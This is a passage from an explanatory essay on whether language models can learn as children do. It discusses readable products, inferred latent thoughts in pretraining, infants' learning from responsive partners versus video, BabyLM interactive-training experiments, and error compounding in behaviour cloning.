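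### When a product is readable

These experiments disagree less than they seem to. A product can stand in for the process that made it if the learner can read the process off it, and this seems to depend on four things:

- Whether the steps leave marks. A fold stays in the paper. By contrast, Caldwell, Atkinson and Renner, in *Experimental approaches to studying cumulative cultural evolution*, note that it is often hard to infer how to tie a knot from the finished knot.
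- Whether different processes lead to products that look the same. The fishing nets were hard because a good net and a bad one could be identical to the eye.
- Whether the learner knows how well the product worked. This could explain the reed-and-clay result.
- What the learner can already do. Derex and colleagues describe the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who lost their older, more knowledgeable members to an epidemic in 1820. For more than forty years the survivors lived without kayaks or bows. They remembered what these looked like, but nobody left knew how to make them.

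An adult who knows long multiplication can easily understand the line "37 × 48 = 1776", but a child who doesn't can learn almost nothing from it. Texts also vary widely in how much they show of the steps behind a result. A mathematical proof or a recipe consists largely of steps, while a weather forecast or a verdict is nearly all result. Because understanding a text depends on what the reader already knows, a model that knows a good deal can learn more from the same page than one that doesn't.

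People may learn less from reading a solution than from finding it themselves, even when the solution is perfectly readable. *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort* describes an experiment in which people looked for combinations that worked and tried to infer the rule behind them. Each successful combination was less helpful for inferring the rule when people could see others' solutions than when they worked alone. This was true even early on, when nobody in the group had found the rule and everyone still had a reason to look for it.

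### Training on inferred thoughts

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gave an early demonstration that models can miss the process behind finished work. Its puzzle resembles an underground map in which several lines run out from one central station and never meet again. The model receives the links between neighbouring stations in jumbled order, along with the name of a terminus, and has to write out the route from the centre. Only the first station after the centre is hard to work out, because the model has to trace the line back from the terminus to find it.

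Because pretraining always supplies the true text so far, the model can predict every station except the first by looking up the link from the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models learned this lookup but chose the line no better than chance. When the researchers had the models write the route backwards, starting with the terminus, the difficulty disappeared. Frydenlund (2024) later found other versions of the puzzle that models can learn by ordinary next-token training, so the difficulty came partly from how the puzzle presented the map. The puzzle still shows that a model can get most of its predictions right but fail at the step that requires thought.

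Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, try to recover the steps that finished text leaves out. They treat web text as the compressed outcome of a longer process of human thought. They argue that a person who reads a research paper partly reconstructs the thinking behind it, and this may be one reason people learn so much from so little text.

Their method cuts each document into short pieces, and a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, writes out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each one. One example is a web page about a statistical technique, whose author tells readers to shift the data so that the average is zero and adds that "This step is necessary". The inferred thought includes the reason, which is that the calculation would otherwise partly measure where the average lies instead of how the data spread out.

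A small model then trains on the combined text by ordinary next-token prediction. Half the time, at random, the thought comes before the piece of text it explains, so the model learns to think and then write. The rest of the time it comes after the text, so the model learns to infer thoughts from text, much like inferring the steps from the answer in the last column of the multiplication table.

The small model had 1.1 billion parameters and was already pretrained. After further training on a limited amount of mathematical web text, it solved 5.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. With the inferred thoughts added to the training text, it solved 25.4%. Both scores are low by current standards, but both came from training on the same web text.

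The comparison is weakened because GPT-4o-mini has far more mathematical knowledge than the small model, and some of it must have been passed on through the thoughts. As a control, Ruan and colleagues trained the small model on step-by-step paraphrases of the web text, and it reached 19.4%. So about two-thirds of the gain came from paraphrasing, and the remaining six points came from adding thoughts to the original text. The paraphrases were written in the style of worked reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much of their benefit also came from extra steps.

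A second experiment mostly avoids the stronger teacher. After a small amount of initial training on thoughts, the model generates several of its own for each piece of new text, favours those that best account for what the author wrote, trains on them and repeats the process. Its results improved over at least three rounds, and improved more when it could choose among more candidates. This process is closer to what a person does when reading, and it shows that a model can get more out of a text than it does by predicting it once.

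However, the inferred thoughts aren't a record of what the writer thought. They are clean and consistent, so they include the 1480 and the 296 but probably not the 1766 that somebody crossed out. A model can also only infer causes that it knows something about, so it can't work out what the doctor saw by reasoning alone.

Two other papers from 2025 describe ways to reward models for reasoning during pretraining. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh and colleagues have the model write a thought before a stretch of ordinary text, and they base the reward on how much the thought raised the probability of the text that followed. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong and colleagues reward the model for naming the right next token after thinking about it. Both methods can use any text for practice at reasoning, so they don't need problems whose answers a program can check. Both also start from a model that has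 already had ordinary pretraining, as Ruan and colleagues did. Developers can also include records of real work steps in the training data, as the K2 Team did with its records of software agents.

### Whether good prediction recovers the steps anyway

A defender of ordinary pretraining could answer that all this is only a shortcut, and Yudkowsky's argument about the web page of prime numbers supports this view. The best possible prediction of "1776" is the sum over all the unwritten steps, so a model that predicts well enough over enough different products must have learned to do arithmetic. Leaving out the steps only makes the prediction harder, and a model learns more from a harder prediction.

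The argument is right that the information isn't always lost, and differences between writers give it further support. Some textbooks include the working, and a model that has learned long multiplication from them can use it to predict pages where other writers gave only the answer. A web corpus therefore contains both finished work and step-by-step records, a mixture that nobody in the fishing experiment had.

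There are some things that better prediction can't fix, though:

- The best predictor might be out of reach. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation before each token, and multiplying two very long numbers takes more than that. The only way for it to manage is to write the steps down, and pages without working don't teach it to do so.
- A cheaper method may be good enough. In the puzzle with the stations, lookup predicted every station but one, and since the loss averages over tokens, a single hard token in a long text has little weight.
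- Sometimes the product really doesn't determine the process. Predicting what a fishing net looks like, however well, wouldn't reveal the order in which somebody tied it. If the goal is to make nets that hold, the order is what one needs to know.

The results on inferred thoughts also count against the strongest version of the argument, since the small model learned more from the same text when the steps were included. That model had only 1.1 billion parameters and little data, so a much larger one might recover the steps by itself. But developers of much larger models now rely heavily on reasoning that the models learn by reinforcement after pretraining, which would be strange if pretraining had already supplied all of it.

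### What the missing steps cost

The difference is a matter of degree. People also learn from finished work, and a fair amount of text records how somebody did something. But text nearly always omits the failed attempts and some of the facts the writer relied on. The gap is smaller in post-training, where models can generate steps of their own.

People learn less from a finished product alone when it is hard to work out how it was made, but seeing the steps adds little when that is easy. The flint results complicate this, because people who could see the whole process learned little more than people who saw only flakes. They learned more when somebody drew their attention to the right part of the process. Physicists who tried and failed to build a laser from published papers in the 1970s had a similar problem.

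Models seem to benefit from seeing the steps that produced finished work, at least in mathematics, where most of the evidence comes from. It would be useful to know whether inferred thoughts help as much in subjects such as medicine or law, where the reasons behind a text are harder to reconstruct.

The transmission claim in the argument from human culture needs a qualification, because copying finished work passes on a skill only to learners who can infer the process from the product. The Inuit who remembered kayaks couldn't do this. The first-stage claim holds up fairly well, since every method here that adds reasoning builds on a model that had first learned from text, and that learning is presumably what enables it to infer the steps. The doctor's note is a bigger problem for the sufficiency claim than the multiplication is. A model can work out 1480 + 296 from what other people have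 written, but it can't recover what the patient looked like if nobody wrote that down.

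## A partner who responds

People learned to strike flakes off flint fastest when their tutor watched them, pointed at the right spot and talked. This kind of tutor shows more of the process than a silent one and also responds to the individual learner. The girl's father responds to her throughout dinner, which a page of text can't do. Psychologists have mostly studied how much this matters by replacing the responsive adult with a recording.

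### What responding involves

When the father responds to what the girl has just done, his behaviour is contingent in at least three ways:

- Timing. He says "spoon" within a second or two of her reaching for it.
- Shared attention. He talks about what she is looking at, or gets her to look at what he is talking about.
- Fit. He says "spoon" to a girl who is still learning the word, and "the spoon behind your cup" to one who knows it.

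A partner can supply one of these without the others. A grandmother who writes the girl a letter can fit every word to what the girl knows, but the letter arrives days later, and she can't see what the girl is looking at.

Infants and adults also influence each other. *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* points out that in most laboratory studies, the face on the screen almost never adapts to the infant's gaze, smiles or babbling, as a real one would. Adults adapt to infants quickly. *Look Who's Talking NOW!*, a paper on how adults speak to infants, describes an experiment in which mothers watched their four-month-olds on video from another room and tried to make them happy by talking. The infants couldn't hear them. In one condition, a hidden experimenter entertained the infant whenever the mother used parentese, the high, sing-song speech that adults use with babies.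 The mothers thought their voices were causing the delight, and they used more parentese.

### Replies to babbling

The clearest evidence on timing comes from babies who can't yet talk. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, Goldstein and Schwade (2008) told some mothers of nine-and-a-half-month-old infants to speak just after their infant babbled, and others to speak at moments unrelated to the babbling. Infants whose mothers replied on time quickly began to use sound patterns from their mothers' speech in their babbling. The other infants didn't, although they also heard their mothers talk. The first group took up a pattern, such as a consonant followed by a vowel, and used it with sounds of their own rather than simply repeating what they heard.

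Infants can also learn from replies that aren't speech. Eight-month-olds produced more mature babbling when their mothers smiled at them, moved closer or touched them just after the infants made a sound, and the change lasted after the mothers stopped. The same behaviour at other moments had no such effect. The infants had nothing to imitate, so they must have learned from their mothers' reactions. Sutton could fairly count this as trial-and-error learning, with the mother's reaction as the reward.

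Timing still matters once children are learning words. Two-year-olds learned new action words when a caregiver taught them without a break, but not when a phone call interrupted the lesson.

### Mandarin for American babies

Young infants can hear differences between speech sounds from any language. Between six and twelve months they become much worse at telling foreign sounds apart, while they get better at the sounds of their own language. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (2003), Kuhl, Tsao and Liu tried to reverse this decline in American infants just over nine months old. The infants came to a laboratory for twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. A native Mandarin speaker sat about three feet away, read to them from children's books and played with toys, calling them by name and often making eye contact. A control group had the same sessions in English.

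The test used two Mandarin syllables that differ only in how quickly the opening consonant reaches full loudness. The infants first learned that turning their heads when one repeating syllable changed to the other made a mechanical toy move. The researchers then measured how often the infants noticed the change. Infants who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7% and the control group scored 56.7%, while guessing would give 50%. After about five hours of Mandarin, the American infants did as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives.

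Two other groups of infants got the same Mandarin speakers, books and toys only through DVDs. One group watched the films with sound, in which the speaker seemed to look at the infant, and the other heard only the sound. Neither group did better than infants who had heard no Mandarin. Infants in the DVD groups each heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, compared with about 33,000 in the live sessions, so the amount of speech can't explain the difference between the DVD and live groups.

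Attention might explain part of it. Observers rated how attentive the infants were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were about 3.5 for live speakers, 2.8 for the films and 1.5 for sound alone. But the infants who watched the films paid much more attention than those who only listened, and still learned no more.

It is less clear that contingency made the difference. A live person differs from a film in other ways, and some infants shared their speaker with one or two others, which must have limited how much she could respond to each. The groups were also small, with only ten infants completing the live Mandarin sessions.

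Kuhl's own explanation involves shared attention. A live speaker looks at the toy she is talking about and infants follow her gaze, which may help them pick out the words and so the sounds within them. According to *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond*, she later proposed that the social brain acts as a gate for language learning. Infants learn from the statistics of the speech around them, and the partner directs their attention and arousal so that they take in the right information at the right time.

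Studies of songbirds suggest another possibility. Kuhl and colleagues note that young zebra finches need contact with a tutor to learn his song, and that blindfolded finches can still learn it if they can peck and groom him. But young birds also learn a recorded song with no tutor present if they have to press a key to hear it, which makes the playback depend on what they do.

Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl (2018) gave nine-month-olds a touch screen that played clips of Mandarin speakers when touched. Infants who used it alongside another infant showed brain responses that suggested they had learned the Mandarin sounds, whereas infants who used it alone didn't. The screen responded to touch in both cases, and the second infant knew no Mandarin. So company itself seems to help, perhaps by making the babies more alert, and some of what looks like the effect of a partner's responses may be the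 effect of company.

Infants can also learn some things from recordings alone. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes infants of eight to ten months who regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and twelve-month-olds who regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home while their parents went about their usual business. If there is a social gate, it may apply to speech more than to learning in general.

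### Video chat

Video chat seems ideal for separating contingency from physical presence, because the person on the screen can respond. In *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2013) taught invented verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. The review *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the procedure. For example, an experimenter turned a toy while saying "I'm meeping this toy". Some children learned from her in person and some by video chat, after a warm-up in which she used their names and played with them. The rest watched a recording of her video chat with another child, so her smiles and pauses came at the wrong moments for them. Each child then saw two film clips side by side, one showing meeping, and the researchers recorded where the child looked when a voice asked for meeping.

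Children learned the verbs in person and by video chat, but not from the recording. According to *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers' Ability to Learn Language* (SRCD, 2013), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, the children who learned also recognised the actions when different people performed them. In the dissertation behind the study, *Blicking through video chats* (2011), Roseberry found that how much the children looked at the experimenter's eyes during training predicted how much they learned.

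In a larger experiment, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018, *Let's Chat*) got a different result. They taught 176 toddlers a single noun, "modi". The speaker put one new object in a bucket that the child couldn't see into and another in a transparent bin. She looked into the bucket and said "I see a modi!" To learn the word, the child had to work out from the speaker's gaze that she meant the hidden object. She was either in the room or on a screen, and she either responded to the child (using the child's name and waiting if the child got distracted) or smiled and talked on a fixed schedule. The table shows which groups later chose the right object more often than chance.

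| Speaker | About 24 months old | About 30 months old |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | Yes | Yes |
| In the room, unresponsive | No | Yes |
| On screen, responsive | No | No |
| On screen, unresponsive | No | No |

Contingent responses alone were not enough for children to learn from a speaker on a screen, and by two and a half, children could learn from a speaker in the room without such responses. The younger children's results are weaker than the table suggests, because a direct comparison found no reliable differences between their four groups.

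Several things could reconcile the two experiments:

- Troseth and colleagues asked for more. Their children saw an object on a flat screen and had to pick out the real one afterwards, whereas Roseberry's test took place on a screen, like the training.
- Roseberry's children heard each word twelve times and had a warm-up that showed them the person on the screen could interact with them. In earlier work that Troseth and colleagues describe, 24-month-olds followed instructions from a person in the room about three times as often as instructions from the same person on television. After five minutes of conversation and games over a live video link, they followed instructions from the screen about as well as from someone in the room.
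- The 2018 children took part before video chat was common, and almost all of them watched television every week. They may have learned that people on screens don't talk about anything near them.
- Recordings in Roseberry's experiment may have been worse than an ordinary film. A person who laughs and waits at the wrong times could put a child off, which would exaggerate the benefit of a responsive partner.

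If the third possibility is right, children can learn when not to try to learn. Troseth and colleagues cite evidence that infants who had first seen a recording of a person reacted less when someone then tried to interact with them over live video. They also report that more toddlers learned a word from video when a parent pointed out that the objects on the screen were the same as those in the room.

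Whatever the cause, the finding that young children learn less from video than face to face is well established. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, combined 122 comparisons from children up to age six and found an average deficit of about half a standard deviation. Their dataset, *Video deficit*, covers about 3,000 children. If children who learned from video scored at the 50th percentile, children who learned in person would score at the 69th (Education Week, 2020). The deficit was about half as large in children over three.

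This average combines the effect of contingency with the effects of all the other differences between a person and a film, including the need to connect a flat picture with a solid object. It is also a difference between two amounts of learning, so children may still learn from film. EdCentral, which summarises education research, reports on a meta-analysis of 63 studies in which young children gained vocabulary from screen media, though less from television and video than from e-books.

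Whether a partner appears to matter can also depend on how researchers measure learning. Bannard and Tomasello (2012), in *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, exposed 24-month-olds to new words either as part of an interaction or without one. When the children heard a word afterwards, they looked at the right object in both cases. When the experimenter asked them to point to it for her, they succeeded only with words from the interaction. Bannard and Tomasello think the two tests measure different kinds of learning. A child might learn to associate a sound with an object just by hearing and seeing them together, but need a partner to learn that people use the word with each other.

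### Talk that fits the child

Parents know a lot about what their children know. In *Parents Fine-Tune Their Speech to Children's Vocabulary Knowledge* (Leung, Tunkel and Yurovsky, 2021), 41 parents played a game with their toddlers in which the parent had to get the child to pick one animal out of three. Parents gave more informative descriptions of animals that they thought their own child didn't know. A parent might just say "the cow", but for a leopard add that it has spots and looks like a cat. When a child didn't know an animal that the parent had expected them to know, the parent adjusted as the game went on.

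So besides speaking simply, parents fit what they say to the individual child, one word at a time. The experiment measured only the parents' speech, but other evidence suggests that this fit affects what children learn. *Look Who's Talking NOW!* reports that 21-month-olds learned new words from parentese, but only those with large vocabularies could also learn them from ordinary speech. The same sentence can therefore teach a new word to one child but not to another of the same age.

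Children can also get replies that fit their needs by asking questions, which is efficient because the adult doesn't have to guess what they are missing. In *Children's Questions: A Mechanism for Cognitive Development*, Chouinard (2007) analyzed transcripts of four children talking with adults at home, from early in their second year to about age five. In about 230 hours, the children asked nearly 25,000 questions, an average of 107 an hour, of which about 76 were requests for information. When adults didn't give them the information, the children tended to keep asking.

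These four children spent the recordings in long conversations with attentive adults, so the rate is probably near the top of the range. Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe (2013) looked at children aged three to five in communities in Belize, Kenya, Nepal and Samoa. Those children also asked questions, but far fewer of their questions were requests for explanations, such as "why" questions, than among American children.

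### Children whom adults seldom address

In many societies adults talk to small children much less than most American parents do. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, made day-long recordings of ten children aged two months to three years in southern Mexico. People spoke directly to them for about 3.6 minutes an hour, perhaps a third of the rate in similar recordings from North America. They overheard talk between other people for about 21 minutes an hour. Yet the children babbled, said their first words and started to combine words at about the usual ages.

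This is the strongest evidence that children don't need much conversation, but it has some limits. The milestones are coarse, so the recordings don't show whether the children knew as many words as others their age. The talk they received came in bursts, and the busiest stretches had nearly four times the average rate, so a child might get a lot from a few good minutes. A microphone also misses most responses that don't involve speech, such as a mother handing her baby the thing he is reaching for. The eight-month-olds whose babbling improved needed only a smile or a touch.

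The Tseltal children presumably learned a good deal by listening to other people. Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan (2001), in *Learning Words through Overhearing*, found that two-and-a-half-year-olds learned a new word equally well whether an adult was teaching it to them or to somebody else. *Let's Chat* cites later work in which children of that age learned from a filmed conversation between two people. A child who overhears gets no replies to what she does, but she can see two other people respond to each other, look at the same things and use a word for a purpose.

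How much children learn from overheard speech might depend on their age or on what they are used to. Weisleder and Fernald (2013), in *Talking to Children Matters*, recorded 29 infants from low-income Spanish-speaking families in the United States. Infants who heard more speech addressed to them at 19 months had larger vocabularies at 24 months, but the amount they overheard was unrelated to their vocabulary. Perhaps children learn to listen in if they spend the day among talking adults, but not if they are used to being the centre of attention.

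*Language Learning with Restricted Input* (Sachs, Bard and Johnson, 1981) describes Jim, a hearing boy who had little chance to converse or to overhear conversation. His deaf parents signed with each other but seem to have signed little to him, and most of the spoken English he heard came from television. At three years and nine months he had a fair number of words, some of them evidently from television, but he put them together in odd ways that aren't typical even of younger children. After an adult began visiting to talk with him, his sentences improved within months.

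Jim learned words from television, though psychologists often cite him as proof that children can't learn language from it. Other children seem to learn words from it too. Kuhl and colleagues cite a review of studies on preschool children which found that television could teach them specific words but not sounds or grammar. Jim was only one boy, and because he also had little conversation in any language, his case can't show whether television failed to teach him more because it didn't respond to him or because people on television rarely talk about things in the viewer's living room.

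For older learners the partner seems to matter less. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* reports that children benefited as much from video chat and live reading as from pseudo-contingent video, a recording in which the reader asks questions and pauses as if listening to the answers. *I'm Doing Better on My Own* reports that other people can even get in the way when adults learn vocabulary.

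### Programs as partners

Researchers have tried to give small language models a responsive partner, usually a much larger model. Most of this work has come from BabyLM, a competition for models trained on about as many words as a child encounters.

In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) began by talking to such models. When they asked one what it liked to do in summer, it repeated the question, then said that winter was about to begin and that the months were getting hotter. Models like this can produce mostly grammatical sentences, but they can't hold a conversation.

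Salhan and colleagues took a model trained on 100 million words and had it continue a dialogue. A large teacher model then rewrote the reply to be more coherent and less repetitive. Further training made the model more likely to produce the rewritten version and less likely to produce the original. The researchers repeated this process over several rounds, and the model's replies became more grammatical and coherent.

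The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. Salhan and colleagues also tried adjusting the teacher's language to the level the small model had shown, but this brought only limited further gains. Models trained on fewer than 100 million words often became unstable, repeating themselves or becoming incoherent, and the teacher's feedback didn't reliably improve them. A baby can't keep up a conversation either, but she still learns from her mother's reactions to her babbling.

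Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model only on conversations between children and caregivers, 10 million words in total. Developers usually split such transcripts into single sentences, which removes the link between a remark and its reply. Padovani and colleagues instead kept stretches of three turns together and labelled the speakers.

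On BLiMP, a grammar test built from sentence pairs (guessing scores 50%), the dialogue model scored only 56%, while a baseline model scored 72%. The researchers also built a conversation test, in which a model had to give a child's real reply a higher probability than a random reply of the same length. The dialogue model scored 64% and the baseline 58%. After further training on pairs of real and random replies, the dialogue model's score rose to 68%, but this gain is less impressive because the test used the same kind of pairs as the training.

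They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model answered a caregiver's remark and received a reward based on a larger model's replies or ratings. Three of the four kinds of reward lowered the model's score on the conversation test, and the fourth hardly changed it. None of the extra training improved the model's grammar much.

Padovani and colleagues review other attempts with similar results. In one, a small model had to summarise a passage well enough for a second model to answer a question from the summary alone. This training changed how the small model wrote but didn't improve its scores on language tests. In the most encouraging attempt, a small model alternated between ordinary next-token training and writing continuations of a text, which were compared with a teacher's. It learned words faster than a model given only ordinary training.

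In February 2026 Choshen and colleagues announced that BabyLM was closing its separate track for interactive training. The track had received too few entries, and none had outperformed the models that learned only from text. Entrants may still use a teacher model within the main tracks, but there are no overall results yet for this year.

Part of the trouble may be practical. The organisers report that models trained on the competition's corpus sometimes produced abusive text, which made long exchanges with a teacher difficult. They have since cleaned the corpus. The tests may also favour text, since most of them compare the probabilities of sentences. Salhan and colleagues point out that such tests don't measure how well a model writes, let alone how well it converses. If a partner mainly teaches a child how to take part in conversation, we shouldn't expect the benefit to show up on BLiMP.

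### Whether a text-only teacher is contingent

These experiments provide much less contingency than the word "interactive" suggests. In Padovani's reinforcement learning, the caregiver's remarks came from transcripts, so the model's replies affected only its reward, not what the caregiver said next. In Salhan's work, the teacher did react to what the small model wrote, but like the grandmother with her letters, it could offer little beyond replies that fit.

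The timing of replies may not matter to a model that learns from text. When an infant babbles at a ball and her father says "ball" ten seconds later, she has to work out whether the word relates to her babbling, and she may already be looking at something else. A prompt reply makes the connection obvious. Training text does the same by placing a reply directly after a remark or pairing a draft with its improved version. If that is all timing does for a child, a model already has a substitute. Prompt replies may also help keep an infant interested, but a model in pretraining learns from every token it receives. Kuhl's infants, by contrast, could ignore the recording, and those who had only the sound apparently did so much of the time.

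Two programs that exchange text can't test shared attention, because they have no table, spoon or toy to attend to together. The model trained on a boy's head-camera videos gives some idea of the value of shared attention, since it learned words only when the utterances matched what the boy was looking at. Adults had created those matches by talking about what was in front of him, and the recording preserved some of the benefit. The video didn't respond to the model, so this also suggests that a learner can benefit from responses meant for someone else, much as an overhearing child does.

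That leaves fit, which a text-only teacher can test. Ordinary training already has a rough version of it, because a token the model predicts well changes the model very little and a surprising one changes it a lot. Similarly, a father may skip the words his daughter already knows. But he also skips words that are far too hard for her, whereas next-token training changes the model most on whatever surprised it, including typing errors and random strings of digits. Adapting the teacher was supposed to make training skip material that is too hard as well, but it helped little.

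A fair test of contingency would need a learner that can see and act in a scene, and a partner who sees what the learner is doing. Until someone runs such a test, the disappointing BabyLM results mainly show that chatting with a larger model is not a quick substitute for reading more text.

### Putting the questions to the partner

The difference is complete for pretraining, because a text can contain a conversation but can't respond to the model. It is only partial for post-training, where developers use simulated users, and people or programs judge the model's own replies. Children's experience varies too, as the Tseltal recordings show, although people react to babies in every community.

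Children learn less well without a responsive partner, mostly early in life. Infants learned foreign speech sounds from a person but not from a film, and their babbling improved only when replies came at the right time. The video deficit, the gap between what children learn from a person and from video, is roughly half as large after age three, and some two-and-a-half-year-olds can learn words from speakers who ignore them. It is still unclear how much of the early deficit comes from missing replies that respond to the child, and how much from not having a person in the room. Jim's case suggests that television alone is a poor way to learn a first language, but one child is weak evidence for a general rule.

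Learning from a responsive partner has improved models' conversational skill a little and their grammar hardly at all. But the experiments have left out shared attention, so they don't show that contingent responses are useless to machines. Models that control robots might benefit more, because a robot and its teacher can look at the same object.

Children have responsive partners before they learn from books and films, while language models start with static text and get responsive partners later. This is a problem for the first-stage claim, because if partners gave children a foundation that nothing else could, a system that started with static text would have a permanent handicap. Kuhl's account is less worrying. It suggests that a partner gets infants to pay attention to the right things, which a model may not need because in pretraining it learns from all the text it is given. The dialogue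 experiments are too small to show which account is right.

Children's questions are a bigger problem for the sufficiency claim than babies' babbling. A model in pretraining can't ask about what its text leaves out. However carefully it predicts the note about antibiotics, it can't get a reply from the doctor who wrote it.

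## Correction of the learner's own attempts

When the girl tilts her spoon too soon, rice lands in her lap. Her father rarely spills anything, so she could watch him eat for weeks without learning what to do after a spill. A system that learns only from recordings of an expert has the same gap in its training. Robotics researchers worked out how much this gap could harm performance years before modern chat assistants existed.

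### How mistakes add up

Suppose a system has learned a task of 100 steps by behaviour cloning, and at each step it has a 0.01 chance of making a mistake. A step costs nothing while the system does what the expert would do, and 1 once it has gone wrong. If the system never recovers, the expected cost of step *t* is the probability that it has made at least one mistake by then, which is 1 − 0.99^t. Over the whole task:

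expected cost = Σ (1 − 0.99^t), for t from 1 to 100, ≈ 37

If the system recovers at once, each mistake affects only one step, so the expected number of wrong steps is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The table gives both sums for other lengths.

| Steps in the task | Expected cost if it never recovers | Expected cost if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 114 | 2 |

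At low error rates, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the cost for a system that never recovers. With an error rate of 0.001, for example, it rises from 4.9 over 100 steps to 18.8 over 200. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost of cloning can grow with the square of the task's length:

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + T² × ε

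*T* is the number of steps and *ε* is how often the clone errs in situations the expert got into. *T* is squared because a mistake can happen at any of *T* steps and can spoil up to *T* steps. In the example the bound is 100, which is no help, since only 100 steps can be spoiled. At an error rate of 0.001 the bound is 10, about twice the true figure.

Predicting a sequence can go wrong in the same way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Matti Kääriäinen that resembles teacher forcing. A system learns to predict each item from the correct previous item and gets 1% wrong. When it has to work from its own previous output, his formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100. This could happen to a system that has to alternate between "left" and "right", because after one mistake it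 stays out of step until another mistake puts it back in step.

The cost is much lower when mistakes are easy to fix. Suppose that an expert who took over after a mistake would end up at most *u* worse off than if the mistake hadn't happened. Then:

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + u × T × ε

With *u* equal to 1, this gives the example's lower cost of 1. But *ε* is now how often the learner errs in the situations its own actions lead to. So even if spilled rice is easy to pick up, the girl has to know how to do it, and she doesn't see that when her father eats neatly.

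### Asking the expert what to do

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) that teaches the learner about its own mistakes:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a system to copy the recordings.
2. Let the system act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to everything collected so far, retrain, and go back to step 2.

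After enough rounds, the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square, provided mistakes are fixable.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. A driver trained only to copy a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all much alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. In DAgger, the learner drives and a human supplies the correct steering for the situations it gets into. The driver trained this way almost never fell off after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15.

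In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against one because none of the recordings showed the expert in that position. With DAgger, the player got stuck just as often at first, but the expert then supplied the moves to get out.

A third test, on reading handwritten words, is the closest to language modelling. The system read a word letter by letter, using its guess at one letter to help with the next. It got 82% of letters right when it treated each separately, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small, but only one letter of the system's input came from its own guesses, so its mistakes could affect only a small part of that input.

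DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in situations the expert would never have got into. The girl's father is fairly close to being such an expert, since he sees her spoon tipping and can steady the dish. But nobody can ask the writer of a web page how she would have continued a paragraph in which a model had already made mistakes.

### When cloning is good enough

For over a decade, the squared bound was a standard reason to distrust cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the bound is often too pessimistic. It takes the clone's error rate as given, whereas they analyzed how well a clone performs after training on a certain number of recordings with the logarithmic loss that language models use.

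They found that the chance of the clone departing from the expert anywhere in the task depends on the number of recordings, not their length. A longer recording contains more examples, so the error rate per step falls. In the example, doubling the task to 200 steps would halve the error rate to 0.005. A system that never recovers would then be off the expert's course for an average of 74 steps instead of 114, which is only twice the 37 for a 100-step task.

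This result requires the expert to act predictably. The system must also use the same rule at every step, instead of learning a separate one for each, and be able to represent what the expert does. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, methods like DAgger can't improve on cloning without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the clone fell no further behind the expert as the task got longer. A simplified test on generating text gave similar but less clear results.

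The racing game result is consistent with this. Its driver was a linear formula applied to a tiny image, which probably couldn't represent how a person steers. The driver was also trained with a different loss.

A language model may not meet the last condition either, because even a very large one can't represent exactly how people write everything on the internet. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that in this case next-token training can choose a model whose output drifts further from the target as texts get longer, even when another model of the same kind would have stayed close. Any training that adds up a loss over single tokens has this problem to some degree. A different method could avoid it in principle, but for one simple class of models, they proved under a standard assumption from cryptography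 that no efficient method can do much better.

LeCun has suggested that the build-up of errors fundamentally limits models that write token by token. These results support the weaker claim that errors build up when a model falls short of its target, and that this is hard to fix by changing the loss. They don't show how much damage a mistake does. In writing, the damage is often small, because a writer can say "no, that's wrong" and continue. A model that has only been pretrained has had few chances to learn this, since finished text usually leaves out such corrections.

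### Whether prediction is a short kind of reinforcement learning

Patel argues that imitation learning is "just short horizon RL". On this view, each episode of reinforcement learning lasts one token, and the model's reward depends on how well it predicted the actual token.

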